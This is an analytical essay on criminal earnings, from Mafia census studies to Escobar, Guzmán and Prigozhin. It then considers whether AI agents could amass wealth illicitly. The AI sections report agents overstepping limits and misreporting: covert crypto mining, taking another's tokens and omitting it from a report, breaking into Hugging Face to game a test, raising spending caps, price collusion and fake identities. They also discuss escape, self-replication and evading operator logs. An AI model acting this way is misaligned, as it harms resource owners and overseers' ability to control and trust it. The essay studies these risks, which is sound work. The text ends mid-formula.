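The best evidence on education comes from the Italian-American Mafia. In 1960 the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, then the main American agency fighting the Mafia, had secret files on hundreds of members. Campaniello, Gray and Mastrobuoni (2016), in *Returns to Education in Criminal Organizations*, looked for 712 of these men in the 1940 census, which had asked Americans about their schooling and wages. They found 414 and studied 311, after excluding those who were in prison, still at school or otherwise unsuitable.

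They compared each mobster with white men of similar age on the same census page, who lived at most a block away. The mobsters had 7.8 years of schooling on average and their neighbours 8.75. The gap opened at about the age of 14, when children either went on to high school or started work. To find out what each year of school was worth, the researchers fitted an equation of this form to each group:

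log(income) = a + b × years of school + c × years of work experience

Here b is roughly the proportion by which income rises with one more year of school. The table gives their results after adjusting for family and other circumstances.

| Group | Extra income per year of school |
|---|---|
| Men born in the United States | 11.8% |
| Mobsters' neighbours | 9 to 10% |
| Mobsters | 7.4% |
| American-born sons of Italians | 6.8% |
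| Immigrants from all countries | 4.8% |
| Immigrants from Italy | 3.2% |

School was therefore worth almost as much to a mobster as to his neighbors, and more than twice as much as to Italian immigrants in general. Slightly more than a third of the mobsters had faced charges for what the researchers called business crimes, such as fraud, bookmaking and tax evasion. Each year of school added at least nine percentage points more for these men than for those charged with crimes such as robbery or murder. Arithmetic and planning help a bookmaker set odds but are of little use in holding up shops.

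Mobsters appear to have underreported their incomes to the census. The incomes they reported were about 20 percent lower than their neighbours', although their houses were worth about 10 percent more. If every mobster reported the same fraction of his income, the logarithm turns that fraction into a constant, which changes a but not b. But mobsters who reported no income at all had more schooling and better houses than the others, so the educated ones probably hid a larger share. If so, the true return was higher than 7.4 percent. The estimates based on housing, which is harder to hide, were similar for mobsters and neighbours.

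Two other problems are harder to solve. Clever boys tend to stay at school longer, so part of the 7.4 percent may come from ability rather than schooling. Campaniello and colleagues argue that this affects both groups equally. If so, the groups can still be compared, but the effect of schooling itself remains unknown. Many mobsters also owned restaurants, shops or other lawful businesses, and the census data can't separate that income from the proceeds of crime. The results may not apply to street gangs. Among 230 young members of drug gangs in Rio de Janeiro, education made no significant difference to pay, while each year of experience added between 5 and 10 percent.

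### The value of knowing people

A mobster also needed contacts, especially because only a mutual acquaintance could introduce him to another member. Mastrobuoni (2014), in *The Value of Connections*, used 800 of the Bureau's files to map who worked with whom. On average, two men were 3.7 introductions apart. Mastrobuoni measured each man's success by the 1960 value of his home, estimated from modern prices at the same address.

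Better-connected mobsters lived in more expensive homes. A man who was one standard deviation closer to the others than average (roughly, in the best-connected sixth) had a home worth between a quarter and three-quarters of a standard deviation more than average. That would put his home between the top 40 percent and the top quarter by value.

Mobsters' connections might be a result of their wealth, since rich men can buy friends. Mastrobuoni therefore used surnames to identify mobsters whose families came from the same parts of Italy as other mobsters' families, because these men had connections they had not paid for. The three-quarters figure comes from this method, and it is uncertain because surnames were a weak guide to who knew whom. House prices are also an imperfect measure of success. Men whom the files described as bosses tended to live in cheaper homes than other mobsters, and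 Joseph Bonanno, who headed a New York family, gave an address in Tucson, Arizona.

Morselli and Tremblay (2004), in *Délinquance, performance et capital social*, found that contacts were linked to higher earnings in other crimes too. Among the prisoners they studied, those who had earned the most tended to know people who did not know one another. Such contacts bring different opportunities, whereas a circle of friends all hear of the same ones. Low self-control was also associated with higher earnings.

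All these studies suggest that skill and contacts raise a criminal's income, as they do in lawful work, but the gains are modest. If each year of school raises a mobster's income by 7.4 percent, four more years would raise it by about a third, which doesn't explain how a few criminals took billions.

### The largest criminal fortunes

The table sets out six of the largest cases. The headline figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked.

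| Who | Figure | What it counts | What anyone is known to have held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pablo Escobar | about $3 billion | Personal wealth in 1989, estimated by *Forbes* magazine | Unknown |
| Joaquín Guzmán, Sinaloa cartel | $12.7 billion | Drug sales over about 25 years | Almost nothing found |
| Bernard Madoff | about $20 billion | Customers' lost deposits | $823 million declared, mostly on paper |
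| OneCoin | about €4 billion | Sales, 2014 to 2016 | Over $300 million earned by one founder |
| Prince Group | about $15 billion | 127,271 bitcoin at the price of October 2025 | The same coins, now in American custody |
| North Korean hackers | about $13 billion | Cryptocurrency stolen up to October 2026 | Unknown |

*Forbes* had no access to Escobar's accounts and estimated his wealth from what people knew of the cocaine trade. Nobody has published a calculation that supports the $30 billion figure given in many later articles. Some of the best-known stories about his cash come from a book by his brother Roberto, who kept his accounts and stood to make money from the book.

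Guzmán's figure comes from the American court that sentenced him to life in prison in 2019. Prosecutors calculated it by multiplying average drug prices by the quantities that witnesses and seizures had linked to him. This was revenue, from which the cartel had to pay growers, smugglers, gunmen and officials. His lawyer said that the government had not found a penny of it. *Forbes* listed Guzmán as a billionaire in 2009 but dropped him in 2013 because it could not verify his wealth.

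Madoff's case shows how unreliable paper wealth can be. After his arrest, he and his wife declared $823 million, but $700 million of that was his own estimate of his brokerage's value. The trustee sold the brokerage's trading business for $1 million and a promise of up to $24.5 million more.

OneCoin was a Bulgarian company that sold a worthless "cryptocurrency" through recruiters who earned commissions. According to its own records, it had sales of about €4 billion and "profits" of €2.7 billion. One founder, Karl Greenwood, received 5 percent of sales and is serving 20 years in an American prison. The other, Ruja Ignatova, disappeared after boarding a flight to Athens in October 2017.

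The Prince Group's coins are easy to count, but most of their value came from the rise in bitcoin's price. At the end of 2020, the same number of bitcoin would have been worth less than $4 billion. The North Korean figure adds the $6.3 billion theft from Binance to an estimate by the tracing company Chainalysis that the country's hackers had stolen at least $6.75 billion by the end of 2025. It uses the coins' value on the day of each theft and includes money that companies later froze.

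### Why lawful fortunes are larger

In December 2025 *Forbes* estimated that Elon Musk was worth more than $600 billion, about 40 times the value of the Prince Group's bitcoin. Walmart, which had sales of $681 billion in the year to January 2025, sells about as much in a week as Guzmán's prosecutors said he sold in 25 years. Escobar came closer to the richest people of his time. The first *Forbes* world list of billionaires, published in 1987, put his fortune at more than $2 billion and that of the richest man on it, the Japanese property owner Yoshiaki Tsutsumi, at $20 billion.

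Musk's fortune is also partly paper wealth, since selling all his shares would lower their price. But he can sell some of them or borrow against them, which accounts for much of the gap. Suppose a lawful company makes $1 billion a year and investors will pay 25 times its annual profit. Its owner is worth $25 billion today because investors will pay for profits the company has not yet made. A trafficker who makes the same $1 billion can't sell shares in his business. He has only the cash he has saved, and would need 25 years to save $25 billion even if he spent nothing and was never robbed or arrested.

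Corrupt rulers may have taken more than any criminal outside government, but they already controlled the treasury. In 2004 the campaign group Transparency International reported estimates that Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades, had embezzled between $15 billion and $35 billion.

### Criminals in office and in arms

Escobar held lawful power only briefly. In March 1982 voters elected him to Colombia's Congress as an alternate, who sits when the main member is absent. The next year a newspaper reprinted a report of his 1976 arrest for drug trafficking, and Congress lifted his immunity from prosecution. He gave up politics in January 1984.

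The cocaine trafficker Roberto Suárez helped finance a military coup in Bolivia in July 1980. The new government protected traffickers, and the United States refused to recognise it and cut off aid. Other officers forced out its leader, General Luis García Meza, after 13 months.

Željko Ražnatović, known as Arkan, robbed banks across western Europe in the 1970s and escaped from several prisons. In 1990 he founded a militia. It fought in the Yugoslav wars with help from Serbia's security service and became notorious for killing civilians. He won a seat in Serbia's parliament in December 1992 and lost it a year later. A gunman killed him in a Belgrade hotel in 2000.

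Yevgeny Prigozhin rose further than any of them. He spent about nine years in Soviet prisons for robbery and other crimes. After his release in 1990 he sold hot dogs in Leningrad, now St Petersburg, and then opened restaurants, where he got to know Vladimir Putin. He later won contracts to feed schoolchildren and soldiers. From 2014 he ran the Wagner Group, a mercenary force that fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, although Russian law bans mercenaries. American officials estimated that it had 50,000 men in Ukraine at its height, about 40,000 of them recruited from Russian prisons.

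In June 2023, after a long quarrel with the defence ministry, Prigozhin's men seized the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow. He called them off within a day. A few days later, Putin said the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, then roughly $1 billion, in a single year. Two months after the mutiny, Prigozhin's plane crashed, killing everyone on board. Western officials suspect that the Kremlin arranged the crash, which the Kremlin denies. Prigozhin had an army for nine years because the government wanted him to have one, and he lost it soon after turning on that government.

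### Does size bring criminals down?

One explanation for these careers is that a criminal enterprise provokes states as it grows, and only a state that sponsors it can protect it. Escobar, Guzmán, Prigozhin and Chen Zhi of Prince Group fit this pattern, as do the North Korean hackers, whom no foreign police force can reach.

But a larger enterprise can pay larger bribes. Guzmán's partner, Ismael Zambada, helped lead the Sinaloa cartel for decades and was 76 when American agents arrested him in July 2024. He pleaded guilty the next year, agreed to a $15 billion forfeiture order, and admitted that he had bribed police, soldiers and politicians from the start. Bribery protected him in Mexico for most of his life, but his trade also made him a target of American prosecutors, whom he couldn't bribe. The cartel has continued without either man, as criminal businesses often do when a state removes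 their leaders.

A state may also tolerate organised crime without sponsoring it. Japanese police counted about 184,000 yakuza, or gangsters, in the early 1960s, and for decades the gangs ran offices with their names on the door. From the 1990s new laws made it steadily harder for them to sign contracts or open bank accounts, and at the end of 2024 the police counted 18,800. In Haiti the state is too weak to stop the gangs, which control most of the capital. Their attacks forced the prime minister to resign in 2024.

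So size seems dangerous to a criminal group mainly when the group harms a state that is strong enough to respond and that it can't bribe. The evidence is one-sided, because a group that grew very large without provoking anyone would probably not be famous.

### Do the ablest people choose lawful careers?

Another explanation is that crime attracts few of the ablest people because lawful careers pay them better. In the census figures, each extra year of school raised lawful pay by 11.8 percent for men born in America, but Mafia pay by only 7.4 percent. If the Mafia paid an American-born man with eight years of school 30 percent more than lawful work did (an invented figure), about six more years of school would make lawful work pay more, even before he considered the risk of prison. A man who had been to college would then have had little reason to join.

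The same figures also count against this explanation. Business criminals gained about as much from each year of school as American-born men did in lawful work, so the explanation fits robbers better than bookmakers and fraudsters. Italian immigrants earned only 3.2 percent more for each year of school. If employers did not reward their education, crime may have been the best use of it. Campaniello and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why some of them joined the Mafia.

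The two explanations lead to different predictions about the largest fortunes. If able people avoid crime, few criminals should ever make billions, whereas if states act against criminals once they grow large, some should make billions and then lose them. Escobar, Guzmán and Chen Zhi fit the second prediction, if the charges against Chen are true. Guzmán reportedly had only about three years of school, yet he built a business with billions in sales. But these three cases don't show how many abler people chose lawful careers instead.

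North Korea trains gifted programmers and orders them to steal, and they have carried out the largest cryptocurrency thefts on record. They can't leave for a better-paid job abroad, and the state protects them from arrest. Because both conditions hold at once, their success can't show whether other criminals are held back more by losing skilled people to better-paid jobs or by arrest.

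## What have AI systems done to get money or access without permission?

A gang that lacks a skill can now often get it by subscribing to an AI system, instead of training people as North Korea trains its hackers. In most published cases of AI in crime, people still choose the victims and keep the money. Researchers have also tested how well AI systems persuade people, earn money and steal when told to. In a few cases, AI agents have used money, computer chips or accounts without permission. Nobody has reported an agent that followed a lasting plan of its own to build up wealth.

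### Gangs that use chatbots

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a gang based in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for several frauds at once. OpenAI banned the gang's accounts after a lead from WhatsApp. Gang members posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. They used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent characters, and produced images of forged passports and legal notices. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026), OpenAI divides the method into a "ping" (contacting a stranger), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money). Maurer's con men used similar methods.

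The Poipet scam gang also used ChatGPT for office work, including staff announcements and records of workers' debts, fines and expired visas, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026). Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape, so captives may have typed some of the messages.

OpenAI thinks the gang may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom apparently lost thousands of dollars. It could not verify the losses and does not know the total, because it can read what people type into its chatbot but can't see their bank accounts. The gang's location is also unclear. The Hacker News puts it in Poipet, on the Thai border, while Help Net Security puts it in Preah Sihanouk, a coastal province.

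In an earlier case, fraudsters ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how they combined an automated chatbot with messages that staff prepared in ChatGPT. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the agency probably defrauded hundreds of people a month by pressing them to complete "tasks" that required large payments.

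Gangs can also buy software built for scams. Di Girolamo (2026), in *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the American research organisation C4ADS, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they had used. One translates chats in more than 100 languages and has a role-play chatbot that suggests replies, so a worker with little schooling can pose as a specialist. The other, called 007TG, let a scammer use 15 messaging and social media services from one screen, send automatic replies and pass a victim on to a colleague. It came with a program that took random screenshots of workers' computers and wrote reports on their behaviour. Managers in the scam compounds had previously done much of this monitoring by searching phones.

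The monitoring program could connect to more than 20 AI models and suppliers, so a gang that lost access to one could switch to another. Some of these models, such as Meta's Llama, are free to download, and a gang that runs one on its own computers has no supplier to ban it. OpenAI's cases therefore cover only criminals who used a service that monitored them.

Di Girolamo could read only part of the programs' code and often had to infer how scammers used a feature from the feature itself. He did not measure how much more money scammers made with the programs. 007TG closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers, though he noted that a marketplace popular with scammers stopped trading the same month.

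These tools may save gangs more on wages than on anything else. The Cambodian gang advertised chatter jobs to people in Bangladesh and India for a basic $800, plus $100 for full attendance. If that was monthly pay, it was about half what the Korean chatter in the Seoul court case earned. Di Girolamo argues that translation lets operators hire people whatever languages they speak. Suppose it also lets a $900 worker keep up 100 conversations, while a $1,700 worker without it could manage 50 (both conversation counts are invented). Monthly wages per conversation would then fall from $34 to $9.

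Scammers have also used AI to impersonate famous people. CryptoPotato's *Coinbase AI Thwarts Stops Elon Musk Crypto Scam* reports that more than 500,000 people watched a livestream in which an AI-generated Elon Musk promised to double any cryptocurrency they sent. The hackers who took over Twitter accounts in 2020 made a similar offer, but they had to break into Musk's real account first. Coinbase, an American exchange, says its AI system challenged customers who tried to pay and stopped $4.7 million, about 91 percent of the money at stake. That would leave the scammers with a little under $500,000, about four times what the Twitter hackers took. Coinbase has an interest in praising its system, and its figures presumably leave out people who paid through other exchanges.

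OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The number of uses is a poor measure of harm, because a criminal can send one AI-written message to thousands of people.

### Tests of persuasion, work and theft

These cases can't show how much AI systems could do without the gangs. Experiments give better evidence, because researchers can give a system a task and measure the result.

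In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford University reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This ability would help a fraudster persuade victims to pay, but he also has to find them, receive the money and stop them from getting it back, which the experiment did not cover.

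An agent that could do paid work would not need to persuade anyone to give it money. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human reviewers judged that a client would have accepted the best agent's work on 2.5 percent of the projects, which would have earned it about $1,700 out of a possible $144,000. Agents have improved a great deal since October 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what current ones could earn.

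Other researchers have tested theft on copies of real financial systems. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, and a thief who finds a mistake in one may be able to empty it. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, reported tests in which AI agents tried to rob simulated copies of such contracts. The agents took up to $4.6 million in simulated money from copies of contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended.

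This result overstates what the agents could do alone, because real thieves had already shown which contracts were worth robbing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then tried 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two that it could rob, for a total of $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all of them cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218 before any laundering costs. Like Herley's email scammer, the agent spent nearly all its effort on targets that yielded nothing. Cheaper or more capable models would improve the margin, and the models tested are now a year old.

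Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated when told to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance of a simulated vending-machine business. The model turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year. It promised a customer a refund and never paid it, and it agreed prices with competing machines run by other AI models. Davies would have called the price agreement a market crime. The model's notes suggest that it had recognised the business as a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers.

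In a more recent experiment with real money, researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale gave AI agents a cryptocurrency wallet holding about $10, with a spending limit of one cent a day, according to 24 Ore's *Agjentët e inteligjencës artificiale i rritën vetë limitet e shpenzimeve kripto*. They told the agents to pay the owner's bills and said nothing about changing the limit. Nine of the ten models raised it at least once in 20 trials, using approval codes that arrived in the owner's email, which the agents could read. The tenth, Claude Opus 5.5, spent up to the limit and told the owner which bills remained.

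The agents that raised the limit were trying to pay the owner's bills, so they gained nothing for themselves. "At least once in 20 trials" could also describe an agent that rarely breaks the limit. An agent that does so in 5 percent of trials on average has a 64 percent chance of doing it at least once in 20 trials.

The researchers then had a simulated fraudster write to the agents, posing as the owner. Five of the ten models raised the limit and paid him at least once, although their only task was to summarise emails. Social engineering can therefore work on an agent with access to money, as it can on accounts staff. Circle, which provides the wallets, said it tells users never to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives the codes. The researchers doubt that users will follow this advice, and built a phone app that requires a person to approve each change physically.

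### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The most serious published case of an agent diverting resources involved ROME, an agent for software work developed by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour according to its scores on many attempted tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, which means running computers to earn new coins.

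The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its own logs and found that they matched moments when the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the team's graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Nobody had prompted the agent to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

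The team calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. In its account of the incident, the team doesn't report how much the agent mined or who would have received the coins. These details matter because mining coins into an account the agent could later spend from would have been a step towards wealth, while running a mining program because similar commands had appeared in its training data would not. The team published no evidence that ROME tried to keep or use any proceeds.

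On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to get it running on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain. Using Sepolia requires a small fee in test tokens, which are nearly worthless and which developers can normally get for free. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model failed to get any, found somebody else's wallet that held enough, and paid the fee from it.

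The model's logs contain a brief argument about whether taking the tokens was acceptable. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model wrote that they were "effectively abandoned" and had no value. It then finished the job and left the payment out of its final report. OpenAI objected that the model had relied on its own judgment about harm when it needed the owner's permission. The omission makes the case worse, but it doesn't prove the model tried to hide anything, since people also leave out details they consider unimportant.

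OpenAI found the payment only on 25 September, three months later, when it audited old runs. A robbed bank notices that its money is gone, but nobody missed these tokens, so no victim complained. OpenAI's public list of such cases had 19 entries by mid-October, but it can include only those that somebody noticed.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards while testing how well they could hack. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat, because Hugging Face held answers to the test. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be working out how the test was scored.

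On either account, the agents were after a better score on a test that OpenAI had set them, and they took access to another company's computers, and perhaps some of OpenAI's own, to get it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying in November that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". Russell has warned about uncontrollable AI for years and was speaking to persuade an audience. OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, which doesn't contradict him.

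AI agents have also used the kind of deception that human intruders use. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute described agents that used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who looks after a shared program and decides which changes to accept. A three-card monte dealer needs accomplices to pose as a crowd, but one agent can pose as many people by writing under different names.

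In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who had no right to see it. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behavior is connected to its training of models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for an agent to read.

### Agents in bank accounts

In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI agents were operating inside customers' accounts at large American banks. Unlike the wallet on Sepolia, these accounts hold real savings, but the evidence is much weaker. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* notes that the claims that agents acted independently of their users came from unnamed people at the banks. Some agents had apparently contacted call centres without specific permission. Jamie Dimon, the head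 of JPMorgan Chase, warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents on financial platforms, but he was not reporting a count.

Most of these agents may have been doing what customers wanted. The News International's *US bank accounts at risk as unauthorised AI agents gain access* (2026) reports that some used valid login details that customers had given them. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) says others seemed to have got in without permission. The investor David Sacks argued that most of the activity came from customers sharing their passwords, which may break a bank's rules but isn't a cyberattack.

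A bank can't easily tell these cases apart, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks much like the customer, whether it is paying his rent, misreading his instructions or working for a thief who bought the password. None of the reports names a customer who lost money or gives the amount any agent moved.

Banks have reason to be wary of outside agents because they may end up arguing with customers about who should pay for a mistake. Some have blocked agents, and others are trying to let them view accounts without moving money. Wells Fargo and Citi have changed their terms so that customers who let an agent handle their money accept responsibility for its errors. According to Engadget, American law would probably treat an agent's mistaken payment as the customer's own decision, so the customer would be unlikely to get the money back.

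## Which of the limits on criminals would also hold for an AI?

None of the AI agents in the published incidents built up any wealth. People still disagree about whether a more capable one could, and they draw opposite conclusions from the history of crime.

### Two readings of the same history

One argument that an AI could outdo criminals is that many successful criminals were ordinary. Davies found most swindlers unimpressive, Joaquín Guzmán reportedly had about three years of school, and Evaldas Rimasauskas got more than $120 million out of Google and Facebook with a borrowed company name and some invoices. If people like these can take millions or billions, an AI system that knows more law, accounting and programming than any of them could presumably take more. Most of the cases we know about are also ones police solved, so they may understate what skill can do.

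The other reading is that intelligence can't be enough, because clever criminals seldom gain lasting power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a general case for this. People often define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, which Patel points out would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, it has little to do with power, because physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. An American president has it because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

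Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate capability from power, and expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced AI (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Patel is less reassuring. He accepts that an AI could seek power, and expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business.

A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that an AI would not be a lone individual like Trevithick. Thousands of nearly identical copies could work towards one goal, and each might combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's skill with people. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, similarly distinguishes what makes a person powerful in a world of markets and governments from what made the human species powerful. If a large group of copies is more like a company than a person, we can learn little about it from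 the careers of clever individuals.

Both readings go beyond the evidence. Each year of school raised a mobster's reported income by about 7 percent, but that estimate covers only human amounts of schooling. It is safer to ask what stopped criminals and whether the same things would stop an AI. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) similarly asks whether theories of crime developed for humans can explain what AI agents do.

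### Betrayal by accomplices

Criminals have to worry that anyone who knows enough could inform on them. This limit is weaker for an AI that can do the work with copies of itself, because a copy has no family to protect and no prison sentence to shorten by informing.

The copies might still not be loyal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that what looks like one agent is often a group of instances running on several companies' models, and that each system's goals depend on its training, instructions and accumulated memories. They argue that an AI in charge of money would have to audit the agents it delegated to, since an agent with different goals could spend the money on its own projects. A crime boss has the same problem with his managers.

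Identical copies would also tend to behave alike. The secrecy formula assumes that insiders act independently, so ten insiders who each have a 2 percent chance a year of exposing a secret have only a 13 percent chance of keeping it for ten years. Ten copies that always behaved the same way would have the same chance as one, about 82 percent. But an investigator who found a question that made one copy confess could use it on all of them. The investigator could also put a copy through the same staged situation a thousand times without its remembering the earlier attempts, which police can't do with a human suspect. This would work less well on a model that could tell when a situation was staged, as Claude seems to have done in the vending-machine test.

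### The cost of attention

The limit set by the cost of failed correspondence has loosened more than any other. In the invented example of Herley's email scammer, the scammer gained $2,000 from each payer and lost $20 on each failed correspondence, so a reply was worth pursuing only if the chance of payment was better than one in 101. If software cut that loss to 20 cents, a chance better than one in 10,001 would be enough, and the scammer could profitably write at length to people who will almost certainly never pay.

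Gangs already benefit from cheap conversation, so an AI acting for itself would have no particular advantage over them and would compete for the same victims. Cheap conversation also doesn't help get a payment past a bank that delays it, and defenders can run decoys just as cheaply.

### Fear of prison

Prison deters some people from committing crimes and keeps others from committing more. It can't deter an AI, which has no body to lock up. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers other punishments and finds them impractical. If the authorities punish a single instance, the user can open a new chat and commit the same crime again, and punishing the whole model also punishes every instance that did nothing wrong.

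Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a sanction that interferes with a competent agent's goal will deter the agent, whether or not it can suffer. An agent that needs money for a project, for example, has a reason to avoid fines. They also cite an experiment in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. That suggests a threat can change what an AI does, though not in the way a court would want.

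Stopping an AI from committing further crimes can be much easier than stopping a person. The Colombian police, with American help, took more than 16 months to find Pablo Escobar after he escaped from prison. A company that suspects one of its own models can switch it off the same day, without a trial. This works only while the company controls every copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, AI systems' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously. If a model did escape and made copies faster than people could remove them, it would be harder to catch than any human fugitive.

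### The need for legal identity

The need for a legal identity limits an AI more than it limits a criminal. A con artist has a real identity, which he can use to open a bank account or sign a lease. The law treats an AI as software or property, so it can't own anything, and banks want to know which person they are dealing with. An AI that wanted an account would have to use someone else's name, as Joseph O'Connor did after the Twitter takeover.

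Cryptocurrency loosens the limit that identity checks place on holding money. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, Marino and Juels (2025) explain that anyone who holds the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it, without having to prove who they are. People gave one agent, Terminal of Truths, a wallet containing a joke token, and the agent publicly promoted the token until the holding was worth more than $1 million.

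The same agents can lose money quickly, and an AI with a fortune would itself be a tempting target for fraud. Marino and Juels describe one agent that sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. Another paid out $100,000 after an attacker inserted a command into its instructions.

Governments still have some control through exchanges and stablecoin issuers, though Marino and Juels note that some exchanges check their customers poorly and that launderers use stablecoins anyway. An AI would face these checks much as a human thief does, except that it couldn't show up in person with a passport.

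### Human hands

An AI can't carry a parcel or attend a meeting, but it can pay someone who can. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires freelancers to register the company and hold its meetings, and the user finds out only once the scheme is running. A website called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise for people to do errands. One advertisement asked for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to a man called David outside a club in Barcelona. Some users call the site a scam, though, and Krook describes many of the people on it as coders and grifters.

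Workers who diluted heroin did not learn the wholesaler's name, and someone who does one harmless part of a crime may not even know there is a crime. English law calls such a person an innocent agent. In one old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. The blame falls on the person who arranged the crime, so if an AI arranged it, there may be nobody to convict.

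Krook works through five scenarios. The table shows whether each person or company would be criminally liable, in his view.

| What happened | User | Developer | Person the AI hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent committed a crime the user did not want | No | No | If he knew |
| The user ordered the crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | If he knew |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | If he knew |
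| Several users gave instructions | Depends on intent | Unlikely | If he knew |
| Agents gave instructions to other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | If he knew |

Krook also counts the AI itself in each scenario, which makes 20 possible outcomes. Liability is clear in one, depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and is absent in nine. Five of those nine concern the AI, which no court would expect to convict today. Among people and companies, four of the 15 outcomes carry no liability. Victims may also be able to sue when prosecutors can't act. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability claim against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

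An AI needs less human labor than it once did, but every person it hires is a potential witness. A courier who knows nothing about the plan can still tell the police which website he used and which account paid him.

### Records that operators can inspect

A con man can keep his plans in his head, but an AI agent usually runs on someone else's computers, and their owner can record what it reads, writes and does. Alibaba's firewall caught the agent that was mining cryptocurrency, and OpenAI found the payment from a stranger's wallet by going through old logs.

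If records and payment checks raise a lone actor's yearly risk of exposure from 2 percent to 20 percent, its chance of lasting ten years under the secrecy formula falls from 82 percent to about 11 percent (0.8 to the tenth power). Exposure becomes more likely than not after about three years instead of 34. If the agent also relied on ten people who knew enough to expose it, each with a 2 percent chance of talking in a year, its chance of lasting ten years would be about 1.4 percent.

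Both rates are invented, and the real rate depends on whether anyone reads the records. OpenAI took three months to notice the wallet payment. Banks have the same difficulty with their millions of suspicious-activity reports.

A yearly rate may also be the wrong measure for an AI agent that works so fast. Suppose each illegal payment has a one in 1,000 chance of being discovered. After 1,000 payments, the chance that nobody has noticed is 37 percent. An agent might make that many payments in a day, while a human thief might take years. The agent could therefore steal a lot before anyone reacted, or be discovered long before it had built up much.

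Whether records limit an AI depends on who runs the computers. If a criminal runs a downloadable model on his own machines, the developer gets no records, and the criminal decides whether to keep any. An agent that got away from its developer would no longer appear in the developer's logs, though whoever supplied its new computers could still look at what it was doing.

### Turning money into compute

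A thief wants money for houses and cars, but an AI would need it first to keep running. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse what it would take for an AI system to support itself without a human sponsor. Their break-even condition is

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

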